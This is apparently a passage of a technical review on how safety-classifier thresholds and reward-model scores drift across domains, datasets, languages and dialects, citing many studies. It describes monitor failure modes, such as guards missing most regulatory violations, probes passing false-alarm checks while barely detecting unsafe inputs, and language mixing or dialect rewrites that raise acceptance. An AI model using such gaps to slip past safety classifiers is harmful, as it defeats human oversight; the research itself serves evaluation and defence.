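Even a small error in a threshold can make a detector miss many harmful texts if their scores are close together. MTK on Llama 2 had an AUROC of 0.942 on one family of harmful prompts. It caught 11.4% of them at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. The other 88.6% scored just below the stricter threshold, so a slight drift in the scores could change whether the detector caught about a tenth of these prompts or all of them.

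### Thresholds that hardly ever flag anything

When Sadhu and colleagues moved their probe's thresholds between regulatory domains, the usual problem was too many false alarms. The guard models they tested on the same 20 domains missed too many violations instead. At its shipped threshold, Qwen3Guard flagged only 8% of violations and 0.2% of compliant cases, so an operator who monitored only false alarms would have thought it was working well.

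The guards' original thresholds were for ordinary safety violations, such as violent content, but here the guards had to detect breaches of data protection or finance rules. Sadhu and colleagues then reset each threshold, first with ten labelled pairs of compliant and violating cases per domain, and later with all the labelled data available for this purpose.

| Scorer | AUROC | F1 at shipped threshold | F1 after ten pairs | F1 after all labels |
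|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.908 | 0.158 | 0.766 | 0.804 |
| LLM judge (8B) | 0.901 | 0.831 | 0.748 | 0.817 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.875 | 0.124 | 0.691 | 0.715 |
| HarmBench classifier (7B) | 0.735 | 0.094 | 0.591 | 0.656 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.749 | 0.265 | 0.542 | 0.580 |

Resetting the threshold greatly improved all four guards' F1 scores. Half the cases are violations, so flagging every case would give an F1 of 0.667. After the reset, Qwen3Guard is well above that baseline, WildGuard is slightly above it, and Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier are still below it. For those two, the low F1 at the shipped threshold makes a new threshold look more useful than it is.

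Resetting the LLM judge's threshold using ten pairs lowered its F1 from 0.831 to 0.748. Estimating a threshold from so few examples introduces error, so a reset is worthwhile only if the original threshold is badly wrong.

Sadhu and colleagues also ran each guard at its shipped threshold on three sets of harmless prompts, so every flag was a false alarm. WildGuard flagged 0.3% of ordinary instructions, 1.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest and 75.1% of the prompts in OR-Bench, which resemble harmful ones. Qwen3Guard flagged 0.1%, 5.6% and 56.8%.

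WildGuard's FPR on real traffic depends on the mix of harmless prompts. If 1% of a service's harmless prompts were like those in OR-Bench and the rest were ordinary instructions, the FPR would be 0.99 × 0.3% + 0.01 × 75.1% = 1.0%. If 5% were like those in OR-Bench, it would be 4.0%. A medical or legal chatbot could plausibly receive a larger share of such prompts than a general one, which would raise the FPR.

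### Images with text

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can also act as safety classifiers. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) asked seven of them to label inputs as safe or unsafe and computed scores from the logits of the first word, as with guard models. They chose thresholds for a 5% FPR on UnsafeBench training images, then applied them to UnsafeBench test images and to HoliSafe-Bench, which pairs each image with a question and labels the combination.

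On the UnsafeBench test images, the false positive rate averaged 5.4% to 6.0%, depending on the scoring method. On HoliSafe-Bench, it averaged 16.2% to 17.4%. The detection rate also rose, from 29.7% to 40.7% for one of the scores, because the old threshold was in effect a lower bar for flagging.

Weng and colleagues then repeated the test with scores calibrated on UnsafeBench labels. For a score averaged over 15 wordings of the same question, calibration lowered the ECE on HoliSafe-Bench from 0.163 to 0.097 but left the FPR at 17.4%. We should expect this from a correction that preserves the order of the scores, because the threshold moves with them. A calibrated score from a single wording had a slightly higher FPR of 19.5%.

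The wording of the question also changes the scores. Across the 15 wordings, which all asked for the same judgment, an input's unsafe score had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and dataset. An operator who edits the instructions therefore needs to recheck the threshold even if the traffic hasn't changed. Weng and colleagues cite a similar result from Safety-Flag, a 2026 benchmark of content moderators, where paraphrasing the policy changed false-alarm rates by up to 48 percentage points.

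How well a threshold transfers between two datasets can depend on which one it was set on. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) fitted activation probes to two vision-language models on two benchmarks, VSCBench and MSSBench. Thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate on VSCBench gave a rate of 1.7% to 13.6% on MSSBench. Thresholds set for the same rate on MSSBench gave 55.0% to 79.5% on VSCBench.

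### Where thresholds held, and why

Thresholds mostly held when the new examples came from the same source as those used to set them. MTK's Dolly threshold gave an FPR close to 5% on other Dolly prompts, and Weng and colleagues' thresholds gave at most 6.0% on new UnsafeBench images. Zhang and colleagues set thresholds on as few as 264 harmless examples and got an FPR of 2.2% to 6.7% on unseen images from the same benchmark. Thresholds also transferred between ToxicChat and WildChat more reliably than from Dolly to either, though not perfectly. ToxicChat and WildChat both contain prompts from real chatbot users, so a threshold set on one service's traffic may be a reasonable starting point for another's.

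Whether a threshold stays within its false-alarm budget depends on how similar the harmless texts in the two domains are. A developer could collect every known kind of attack and still set a bad threshold if the harmless examples were all tidy instructions written for a dataset.

Similar base rates of unsafe content are weak evidence that a threshold will hold on a new dataset. In Weng and colleagues' experiment, 38% of the UnsafeBench test images and 43% of the HoliSafe-Bench inputs were unsafe, yet the false positive rate roughly tripled.

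Factuality scores show a comparable change. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) split chatbots' long answers into single claims and scored each claim by how strongly ten other answers to the same question supported it. For each of five chatbots, the share of correct claims differed by only about 2 to 5 percentage points between a set of biographies and a set of answers on science and geography. But the AUROC was lower on the science and geography answers for all five chatbots, falling from 0.79 to 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A change in the share of correct claims can't cause such a drop, so the scores of correct claims, incorrect claims or both must have changed.

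Bouchard and colleagues filtered out unreliable claims using percentiles of the scores, so their method didn't need a fixed threshold to transfer. Percentiles are unaffected if all scores rise or fall together. Removing the lower-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims raised the accuracy of its biographies from 72% to about 90%, and filtering improved accuracy for every chatbot on both datasets. But the rule removes the same share of claims however many are wrong, so a median cutoff would discard half the claims of a chatbot that made no mistakes.

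Resetting the threshold made Qwen3Guard usable on regulatory cases because it still ranked them well, but in other experiments the ranking failed too. When Sadhu and colleagues built a probe only from regulatory and professional-advice data and tested it on ordinary safety datasets, its average AUROC was 0.55. When they swapped the two kinds of data, the average was 0.48, slightly worse than chance.

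Zhang and colleagues' probes also failed to rank unsafe inputs reliably above safe ones on the other benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.67. Resetting the thresholds on harmless target examples brought the FPR on those same examples to between 4.2% and 5.1%. At those thresholds, the probes caught only 6% to 14% of unsafe inputs on average, while flagging 5% of inputs at random would catch 5%. Choosing the best possible threshold with the target's own labels raised the upper figure only to 15%, while probes trained on the target benchmark caught 34% to 89%. Some thresholds from VSCBench kept the FPR on MSSBench near 5% without a reset, so a team that checked only false alarms could have deployed a probe that barely distinguished unsafe inputs from safe ones.

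## Does a reward model's score have an absolute meaning at all?

A guard model learns from texts that annotators labelled one at a time, so its score at least has a correct probability to match. Most reward models learn only from annotators' choices between two answers to the same prompt. These choices usually don't show whether either answer is good. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) let annotators mark both answers to a prompt as invalid, but left those annotations out of the training data.

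### What comparisons can and can't fix

Developers usually turn these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams. If r(*x*, A) is the score of answer A to prompt *x*, then

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(*x*, A) − r(*x*, B))

where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)) converts any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred.

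Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, describes the usual procedure. The developer adds a small layer to a language model so that it returns one number for a prompt and an answer. For each pair in the training data, the developer computes

loss = −log σ(r(*x*, chosen) − r(*x*, rejected))

and adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss. The loss is small if the chosen answer outscores the rejected one by a wide margin.

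Now add to every score an amount C(*x*) that depends only on the prompt:

new difference = [r(*x*, chosen) + C(*x*)] − [r(*x*, rejected) + C(*x*)]

= r(*x*, chosen) − r(*x*, rejected)

The difference doesn't change, so the loss doesn't either. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that infinitely many reward models therefore fit the same data equally well.

Statisticians have long known a milder form of this problem. In a sports league, adding the same constant to every team's strength score leaves all predictions unchanged. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends choosing the constant that makes the scores sum to zero, because this gives the most precise estimates overall. A league needs only one constant because matches connect all its teams. A reward model's training data compares responses only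 within the same prompt, so each prompt needs its own constant.

The table shows two prompts with two answers each, before and after a shift.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Prompt 2 | −0.8 | −2.3 | 1.5 | 0.201 |
| Prompt 1, lowered by 5 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Prompt 2, raised by 3 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.201 |

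Suppose a developer keeps every answer that scores above 0 to train another model. With the original scores, the filter keeps both answers to prompt 1 and neither answer to prompt 2. If we lower the scores for prompt 1 by 5, it keeps nothing, and the highest of the four scores now belongs to prompt 2. If we also raise the scores for prompt 2 by 3, the filter keeps both answers to prompt 2 and neither answer to prompt 1. The reward model's loss is the same in all three cases, so its training data can't be used to determine which set of scores is right.

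The preference data do determine the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. This difference is the natural logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) that an annotator prefers the first answer. A difference of 0.5 means odds of 1.6 to 1, or a 62% chance, and a difference of 1.5 means odds of 4.5 to 1, or 82%. Differences also add up, so if A scores 0.5 above B and B scores 1.5 above C, then A scores 2 above C, and annotators should prefer A to C 88% of the time.

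Lambert also describes reward models as giving the probability that a text is "of high quality", meaning that it would be the chosen answer in a pair, which depends on the other answer. Applying σ to a single score of 2 gives 88%, the chance of beating an answer that scores 0, but the data don't determine what an answer scoring 0 would look like. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore concludes that a single Bradley-Terry score has no probabilistic meaning on its own, and that uses such as safety gating need an extra calibration step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises developers to judge a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and its effects in use.

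### How large is one point of reward?

Even the scale of the differences between scores depends on how noisy the annotators' judgments are. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that annotators perceive the true difference in quality plus logistic noise with a scale of 1. One point of reward is therefore a difference in quality equal to the scale of this noise. If annotators' judgments of poems were twice as noisy as their judgments of tax advice, one point would represent twice as large a difference in quality for poems as for tax advice.

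The loss function can also change what a difference in scores means. Some developers ask annotators how much better the chosen answer is, then subtract a margin from the difference before computing the loss. Wang and colleagues calculate that if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher, the standard loss is 0.31, but it rises to 2.13 if annotators called the answer "much better", which carries a margin of 3. The larger loss makes training widen the difference, which then depends on how much better annotators say the chosen answer is as well as on how many would agree.

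Overfitting can also make score differences too large. If a network can memorise which answer won each pair, it can always lower its training loss by widening the gap between their scores. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the internal representations of chosen and rejected answers moved further apart throughout training. Wang and colleagues trained on their comparisons only once, because further passes drastically raised the loss on new pairs. A reward model could thus rank two new answers correctly but greatly overestimate how many people would prefer the higher-scoring one.

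### Why scores can still seem comparable across prompts

In practice, a reward model's score levels for different prompts are linked. Hong and colleagues describe a reward model as many Bradley-Terry models, one for each prompt, merged into a single network. What the network learns from history questions also affects its scores for cooking questions.

Suppose a very simple reward model uses two features of a prompt and answer:

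score = *a* × (number of factual errors) + *b* × (1 if the prompt is about cooking, otherwise 0)

Two answers to the same prompt can contain different numbers of errors, so the comparisons determine *a*. If *a* is −1, an extra error lowers the score by one point on every topic, and that part of the scale is comparable across prompts. But both answers to a cooking prompt get the same *b*, which cancels when their scores are compared, so the comparisons never determine *b*. If *b* started at 3, all answers about cooking keep three extra points.

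Hong and colleagues derive the same result for the last layer of a real reward model. Each update to that layer is proportional to the difference between the two answers' internal representations, so whatever the answers share has no effect on it. The layer starts with random weights, so part of a prompt's level can be random. The rest of the network also changes during training, and its features don't separate the topic from the quality of the answer as neatly as in the example. Training on one set of prompts can therefore unintentionally change the level of another set.

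*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives a more optimistic theoretical result. It assumes that the true reward is a smooth function of an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and the answer together. It proves that with enough comparisons, the learned scores approach the true ones up to a single constant. However, the proof covers only pairs like those in the training data. If each training pair compares two answers to the same prompt, the proof guarantees only the score differences between answers to the same prompt. The cooking example satisfies the smoothness assumption for any value of *b*.

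Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *ResponseRank*. If annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no grounds for comparing a poem's score with a program's. Their method estimates how strong each preference was from signs such as how quickly an annotator decided or how many annotators agreed. This could make a point of reward closer to the same size across domains, but it can't set the level of the scores, because C(*x*) cancels from the strength of a preference just as it does from its direction. The signs can also be weak. In one dataset of human preferences, response time had a correlation of only −0.05 with agreement among annotators.

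Scores can also be comparable across prompts because the reward model ignores the prompt. Such a model would have no prompt-dependent level, but it might only be measuring length. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) splits the difference between two scores into a part that remains when the prompt is unknown and a part that depends on the prompt. Standard training can reduce the loss by increasing only the first part. Similar score distributions for poems and tax advice therefore don't show that the model judges both by the same standard of quality.

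### Ways to give zero a meaning

Developers can restrict the level of a reward model's scores, or add data that determine it. The meaning of a zero score depends on the method, and some methods leave the level of the scores for each prompt arbitrary.

| What the developer adds | What a score of 0 then means | Is each prompt's level still arbitrary? |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty on the sum of each pair's scores | Midway between two answers to that prompt | No, but every prompt has the same average |
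| One shift based on human demonstrations | The average score of the demonstrations | Yes |
| Ratings of single answers | The lowest rating, such as "not helpful" | No |
| Comparisons across prompts | Nothing in particular | No |
| Harm labels for single answers | The border between harmful and harmless | No |
| Correctness labels for single answers | A 50% chance of being correct | No |

Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. The penalty would move the pairs in the earlier example to about (0.25, −0.25) and (0.75, −0.75). A filter at 0 would then keep the better answer to each prompt, even if both answers were terrible.

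Ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, can need a training penalty that discourages arbitrary shifts in each model's scores. Suppose one model scores two answers 4 and 3, another scores them 0 and 2, and the developer uses the lower score for each answer. The combined scores are 0 and 2, so the second answer wins. Without the penalty, adding 10 to both of the second model's scores doesn't change its training loss, but the combined scores become 4 and 3, so the first answer wins.

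To prevent extreme scores, Hong and colleagues use a looser version that penalizes the average score of a whole batch of pairs. The penalty can still be zero if the answers to one prompt average 5 and those to another average −5.

For InstructGPT in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores by the same constant so that answers written by human labellers scored 0 on average. A positive score then means "better than the average human demonstration", but only if the levels of different prompts were already comparable. In the earlier example, the best answers to the two prompts score 4.1 and −0.8, and a common shift leaves them 4.9 points apart whether or not that gap reflects quality. If every prompt had its own demonstration, subtracting the demonstration's score from the score of another answer to the same prompt would remove C(*x*), because both scores contain it.

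#### Ratings and comparisons across prompts

Training a reward model on ratings of single answers ties its scores directly to the rating scale. In HelpSteer2, annotators rated the helpfulness of each answer from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful). Wang and colleagues trained a regression model to predict these ratings by minimising the squared error. They consider its scores suitable for filtering with an absolute threshold, and Bradley-Terry scores suitable only for choosing between answers to the same prompt.

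They also collected comparisons of the same answers, so they could test both approaches on matched data. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers, the regression model was right 93.0% of the time, and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch was right 92.7% of the time. The fixed scale therefore didn't reduce accuracy here.

Their most accurate model, at 94.1%, started as the regression model and was then trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Its scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, although its original scale was 0 to 4. An answer that scored −15 was as likely to be a chosen answer as a rejected one. The last step in building the model extrapolated the weight changes from training, which may have widened the range further, but the Bradley-Terry loss did nothing to keep the scores on their original scale.

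Ratings have their own weaknesses. Wang and colleagues call the regression scores well calibrated because they usually stay between 0 and 4 and each number has a stated meaning. Scores can meet both conditions even if answers that score 3 don't have an average rating of 3, and that average could differ between poems and tax advice. Ratings are also coarse, since annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with the same helpfulness rating.

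Another option is to have annotators compare answers to different prompts. When an annotator compares an answer to prompt 1 with an answer to prompt 2, the difference in scores includes C(1) − C(2), which no longer cancels. With enough comparisons to connect all the prompts, only one constant for the whole dataset remains arbitrary. Scores would then be comparable across prompts, but a score of 0 would still have no meaning of its own.

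Sun and colleagues argue that comparing answers to different prompts could make the labels more accurate, because those answers differ more in quality on average and annotators make fewer mistakes when the difference is larger. In one of their examples, annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average quality varied as much between prompts as quality does within each prompt, their formula would give 72.5% for pairs from different prompts.

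The argument assumes that annotators' error rate depends only on the size of the difference in quality. Comparing a poem with tax advice may be harder than comparing two poems, and annotators might favor the response to the more interesting prompt. Cross-prompt comparisons put the scores on a common scale, but that scale reflects how annotators judged these unusual pairs.

Sun and colleagues also propose training a classifier to predict from a single answer whether that answer won its comparison. The classifier's score is the log-odds of winning, so 0 means an even chance against the kind of opponent in the training data. If all comparisons are between answers to the same prompt, a poor answer can still score above 0 when the other answers to its prompt are worse.

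#### Labels for harm and correctness

Dai and colleagues combined comparisons with absolute labels in *Safe RLHF* (2023). Annotators chose the more harmful of two answers, and also labelled each answer as harmful or harmless. The resulting cost model gives each answer a cost *c*, which is higher for more harmful answers. Its loss has three terms:

loss = −log σ(*c*₁ − *c*₂) − log σ(*s*₁ × *c*₁) − log σ(*s*₂ × *c*₂)

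Here *c*₁ is the cost of the more harmful answer and *c*₂ that of the less harmful one. Each *s* is 1 if the answer is harmful and −1 if it is harmless. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other terms in effect compare each answer with an imaginary one on the border between harmful and harmless, whose cost is always 0.

Suppose both answers are harmless and have costs of 2 and 1. The loss is 0.31 + 2.13 + 1.31 = 3.75. Lowering both costs by 4 leaves the first term at 0.31 but reduces the other two to 0.13 and 0.05, so the loss falls to 0.49. The loss on the training data now favors a particular level for the costs, and the sign of a cost indicates whether the answer is harmful.

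The size of the cost is harder to interpret. The first term fits differences in cost to how often annotators find one answer more harmful than another, while the other terms fit the cost itself to how often they call an answer harmful. Because the same number is fitted to both, a cost of 2 needn't mean an 88% probability of harm. The meaning of zero also depends on the base rate of harm. Even if costs were exact log-odds of harm in training data where half the answers were harmful, an answer with a cost of 1 would have only about a 13% probability of being harmful in a setting where 5% of answers are harmful.

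A loss can use zero as a threshold without making it an absolute level of quality. Hong and colleagues compare their method with an earlier loss that pushes the score of every chosen answer above 0 and that of every rejected answer below 0. Because this loss uses only the comparisons, it also pushes the score of the better of two terrible answers above 0.

For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, developers can use correctness as the label. As Lambert explains, an outcome reward model estimates the probability that a solution ends in the correct answer, and a process reward model estimates whether each step is correct. Both learn from labels for single solutions or steps, so adding C(*x*) would change the loss. Some researchers also use the term "outcome reward model" for a Bradley-Terry model trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, but the absolute level of that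 model's scores is still arbitrary.

Many outcome reward models give a score at every token (a word or part of a word), so the final probability depends on how developers combine the scores. If two tokens have log-odds of 4 and −2, averaging the log-odds first gives a 73% chance of success, but averaging the two probabilities gives 55%. The probability that a single step is correct also differs from the probability that the whole solution is correct. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is 60%.

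### Replacing scores with ranks

A developer can also discard the scale instead of fixing it, and keep only the order of answers to each prompt. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) first tested how much the scale varied. They trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They then had a reference model, the chatbot before further training with rewards, write 100 responses to each of 10 random test prompts. They plotted each response's score against its rank among the 100 responses to the same prompt.

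Balashankar and colleagues call a reward model calibrated if its scores match the responses' ranks. For most prompts, the scores were far from the ranks, and the size of the gap depended on the prompt. The same score could therefore correspond to a high rank for one prompt and a low rank for another.

Even a perfect Bradley-Terry model could fail this test, because nothing in its training requires scores to equal ranks. Scores can also differ between prompts because the chatbot answers easier prompts better. The test shows that a raw score is a poor guide to how an answer ranks among answers to the same prompt, but it can't show how much of the variation is arbitrary. It also covers only one reward model and ten prompts.

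They fix this by replacing each answer's score with the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score lower, counting ties as half. An answer that outscores 90 of the 100 responses gets 0.9. Adding C(*x*) to every score for that prompt doesn't change this number, and neither does stretching the scale, as long as the answers stay in the same order.

The rank is only an estimate because it depends on which responses the reference model happens to write. The error bound that Balashankar and colleagues give is

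error ≤ √(log(2/δ) ÷ 2*K*)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where *K* is the number of responses. With 100 responses, all ranks for a prompt are within about 0.14 of their true values with 95% probability. Bringing that down to 0.05 would take about 740 responses per prompt. The estimate also needs the reference model to answer every prompt many times, which would be expensive for a large collection of existing conversations.

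On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, training the chatbot further with ranks instead of raw scores raised its win rate over the reference model more than several other methods did for the same amount of change to the chatbot. On summarization, it did about as well as the best of them. A larger reward model judged the answers, and it agreed with human preferences only 76% to 78% of the time.

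However, a rank doesn't measure absolute quality. Balashankar and colleagues prove that if there are no ties, the reference model's ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 for every prompt. Their average is therefore 0.5 whether the model answers a prompt perfectly or gets it wrong every time. A filter that keeps answers ranked above 0.9 keeps a tenth of the reference model's answers to each prompt, even if every answer is harmful.

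Ranks also don't show how large the differences between scores are. Three answers with scores of 3.0, 2.9 and −4.0 have the same order as three with scores of 3.0, −3.9 and −4.0, although the middle answer scores close to the best in the first case and close to the worst in the second. Any answer that beats all 100 responses gets a rank of 1, however much higher it scores.

Finally, the rank depends on the reference model. If a developer replaces the reference model with a better one, the same answer's rank can fall from 0.9 to 0.5. A threshold of 0.9 then requires a better answer than before, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

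## How far do reward scores drift across tasks, languages and the models that wrote the text?

Training on comparisons doesn't determine the level of each prompt's scores, but a reward model could still end up with similar levels everywhere. Researchers have to test whether it does, and they can measure three things. Accuracy is how often the answer that people preferred gets the higher score. Calibration of the margin is whether a score difference of 1.5, for example, means that 82% of people prefer the higher-scoring answer. The level is the average score of a group of texts, which should be the same for two groups of equal quality.

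Suppose a reward model scores two English answers 1 and −1, and their faithful Spanish translations 4 and 2. Accuracy and margins are the same in both languages, but a filter that keeps answers scoring above 1.5 discards both English answers and keeps both Spanish ones. If the Spanish scores were 4 and −4 instead, accuracy would stay the same, but the wider Spanish margin would imply near certainty about which answer people prefer.

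Most benchmarks report only accuracy. In *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing is right 25% of the time. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 was right on 96.9% of safety prompts, 67.2% of mathematics prompts and 37.5% of prompts with a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u". These gaps may reflect difficulty rather than drift, since a forbidden letter is easy to overlook. One of the six domains also tests margins, using questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. To do well, a reward model must score right and wrong answers further apart than it scores two right answers, such as "red" and "green". No domain tests whether scores are comparable across prompts.

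### New prompts and new answers

In an early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a small open reward model on human comparisons between summaries, similar to its English training data. The prompt was the text to summarize and the answer was the summary. They machine-translated the prompt, the answer or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages. They computed ECE from the probability, implied by the margin between the two scores, that people preferred the higher-scoring summary.

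| Prompt | Answer | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 0.145 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 0.108 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 0.200 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 0.198 |

Translating the answers caused most of the decline. Accuracy was almost seven points lower on translated answers than on English ones. If the calibration error was all overconfidence, the model's average confidence fell only from about 87% to 86%.

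LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced random words in the summaries. As they changed more words, calibration first got worse and then became better than on the original summaries, because confidence eventually fell as far as accuracy had. The model was most overconfident on text that was only slightly unfamiliar. Results on the translations were similar to those on texts with about 15% of their words changed. The study tested only one model on one task, and machine translation may have blurred real differences between the summaries, which would have made choosing between them harder for people too.

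Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer reward models. They trained the reward models on answers from 17 language models, then tested them on new prompts and on answers from four other language models. The reward models agreed less with the rankings of the model that supplied the labels when the answers came from new language models than when only the prompts were new. But those four models were all small, and their answers may have been closer in quality and so harder to rank.

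Margins can still be useful for judging confidence. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 186,000 chatbot replies from WildChat, using the user's next message to sort each reply into one of four levels of satisfaction. The score is the expected level, from 1 to 4. On the benchmark RM-Bench, the model was more accurate on pairs with larger margins. They fitted a logistic curve on half of the benchmark's pairs to convert margins into probabilities, then tested it on the other half. Both halves come from the same source, so good calibration on the second half is not evidence that the curve would hold on other text.

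### Dialects and languages

Rewording a text in another dialect can change its score even if the meaning stays the same. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used rule-based software to rewrite 1,843 RewardBench items in African American Language, also called African-American English. The accuracy of 17 reward models fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one item, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. One model preferred the refusal when the exchange was in standard English, but preferred the reply that revealed the PIN when the exchange was in African American Language.

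The evidence on whether reward models score African American Language lower is mixed. All 17 models gave the rewritten answers lower scores on average, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03, where 0.8 usually counts as large. But when Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 human-written pairs, with one text in each dialect, 11 of the 17 models gave the African American Language versions a higher average score, although two of those differences weren't significant. Speakers of the dialect had rated the naturalness of some of the software's rewrites at only 3 out of 5, so the models may have been penalizing odd wording, which could also have affected the accuracy figures. The human-written texts had no prompts, though, so scoring them is less like how developers use reward models.

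Differences between languages are clearer. *M-RewardBench* contains human translations of RewardBench into 22 languages, and *mR3* (2025) cites it as evidence that reward models are less accurate in other languages than in English. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare how high four reward models and four LLM judges scored the same content in different languages. Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average score was −0.81. Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew were near the top and English was at the bottom.

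One reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, picked the better answer to safety prompts 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones passed the same threshold. For the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", the model correctly gave the higher score to an answer that challenged the premise in both languages. But the worse answer scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, so it passed the threshold only in Ukrainian.

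Zhou and colleagues suspected that reward models give higher scores when they are less certain. Texts that were less predictable to the underlying language model did tend to score higher, but language still predicted the score after the researchers controlled for predictability. The languages with the highest and lowest average scores were largely the same across reward models, but the correlation between two models' average scores by language was sometimes close to zero. Language corrections for one reward model may therefore not work for another.

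As with dialects, separate thresholds work only if the system recognizes the language. Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside English sentences, and a standard detector labelled 44% of these prompts as English. The English threshold was lower, so the share of accepted answers rose from 50% to 75%.

### Prompts and datasets

Score levels can also differ between prompts in the same language. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) split the variation in scores into differences between prompts and differences between answers to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, the between-prompt share of the variation in human ratings was about zero, so average answer quality was about the same for each prompt. In the scores of six reward models, that share was 34% to 64%.

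Prompt length explains some of this. Every reward model and judge tested gave lower scores on average to the longer half of HelpSteer2's single-turn prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings of the two halves didn't differ significantly. When the prompts were split by topic instead, the halves' average scores differed by less than 0.15 standard deviations. But each half contained many topics, so larger differences between, say, poems and tax advice could have cancelled out.

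A prompt's level mixes useful information about quality with drift, so removing all of it can make a filter worse. In an older dataset, HelpSteer, people rated the answers to some prompts higher than those to others. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used each reward model to select the top 30% of all answers, then repeated this after subtracting each prompt's average score on a separate set of reference answers. The subtraction kept the order of answers to every prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

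The share of answers that a threshold kept also changed between the two datasets. A threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% of the other half. On HelpSteer2, it kept 46% to 60% for five of the six reward models. Some of this increase may reflect better answers, since HelpSteer2's came from different chatbots. In a separate test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set thresholds to limit the share of poorly rated answers among those kept. For four of the six reward models, this share stayed within five percentage points of its original value.

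A reward model that is more accurate on pairs can be worse for filtering. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained two versions of a small reward model, only one of which had each prompt's average rating as part of its target. The version without it was slightly more accurate on pairs, at 76.1% against 75.3%, but the answers it selected were 0.12 points worse. They also tested WildReward, which Peng and colleagues describe as giving more consistent scores across conversations. The answers WildReward selected had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of 3.20 to 3.33 for the six other reward models.

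### Models whose answers score too high

Reward scores can also depend on which model wrote the answer. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) had five reward models score many chatbots' answers to the 805 questions in the AlpacaEval benchmark. They compared each chatbot's average score with its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, which is based on users' votes. Chatbots with higher ratings generally got higher scores, but Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO sometimes outscored chatbots with much higher ratings.

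Elo ratings imply how often one chatbot should beat another. If the difference between chatbots O and R is Elo(R) − Elo(O), then

P(O beats R) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Elo(R) − Elo(O)) ÷ 400))

Zhu and colleagues compared this with the win rate implied by the reward scores. They divided the gap by the larger of the Elo-based win rate and one minus that rate, and called the result the mismatch degree. For Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO against GPT-4o-mini, the mismatch degree ranged from 0.16 to 0.64 across the five reward models. If users preferred Gemma's answer 40% of the time, for example, a mismatch of 0.64 in Gemma's favor would mean the reward scores implied a 78% win rate.

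Zhu and colleagues chose this pair because it had the highest mismatch, so it isn't typical. Arena users also wrote their own prompts, and a chatbot could do better on AlpacaEval's questions than on theirs. But a difference in the questions can't explain why the gap varied fourfold between reward models that scored the same answers.

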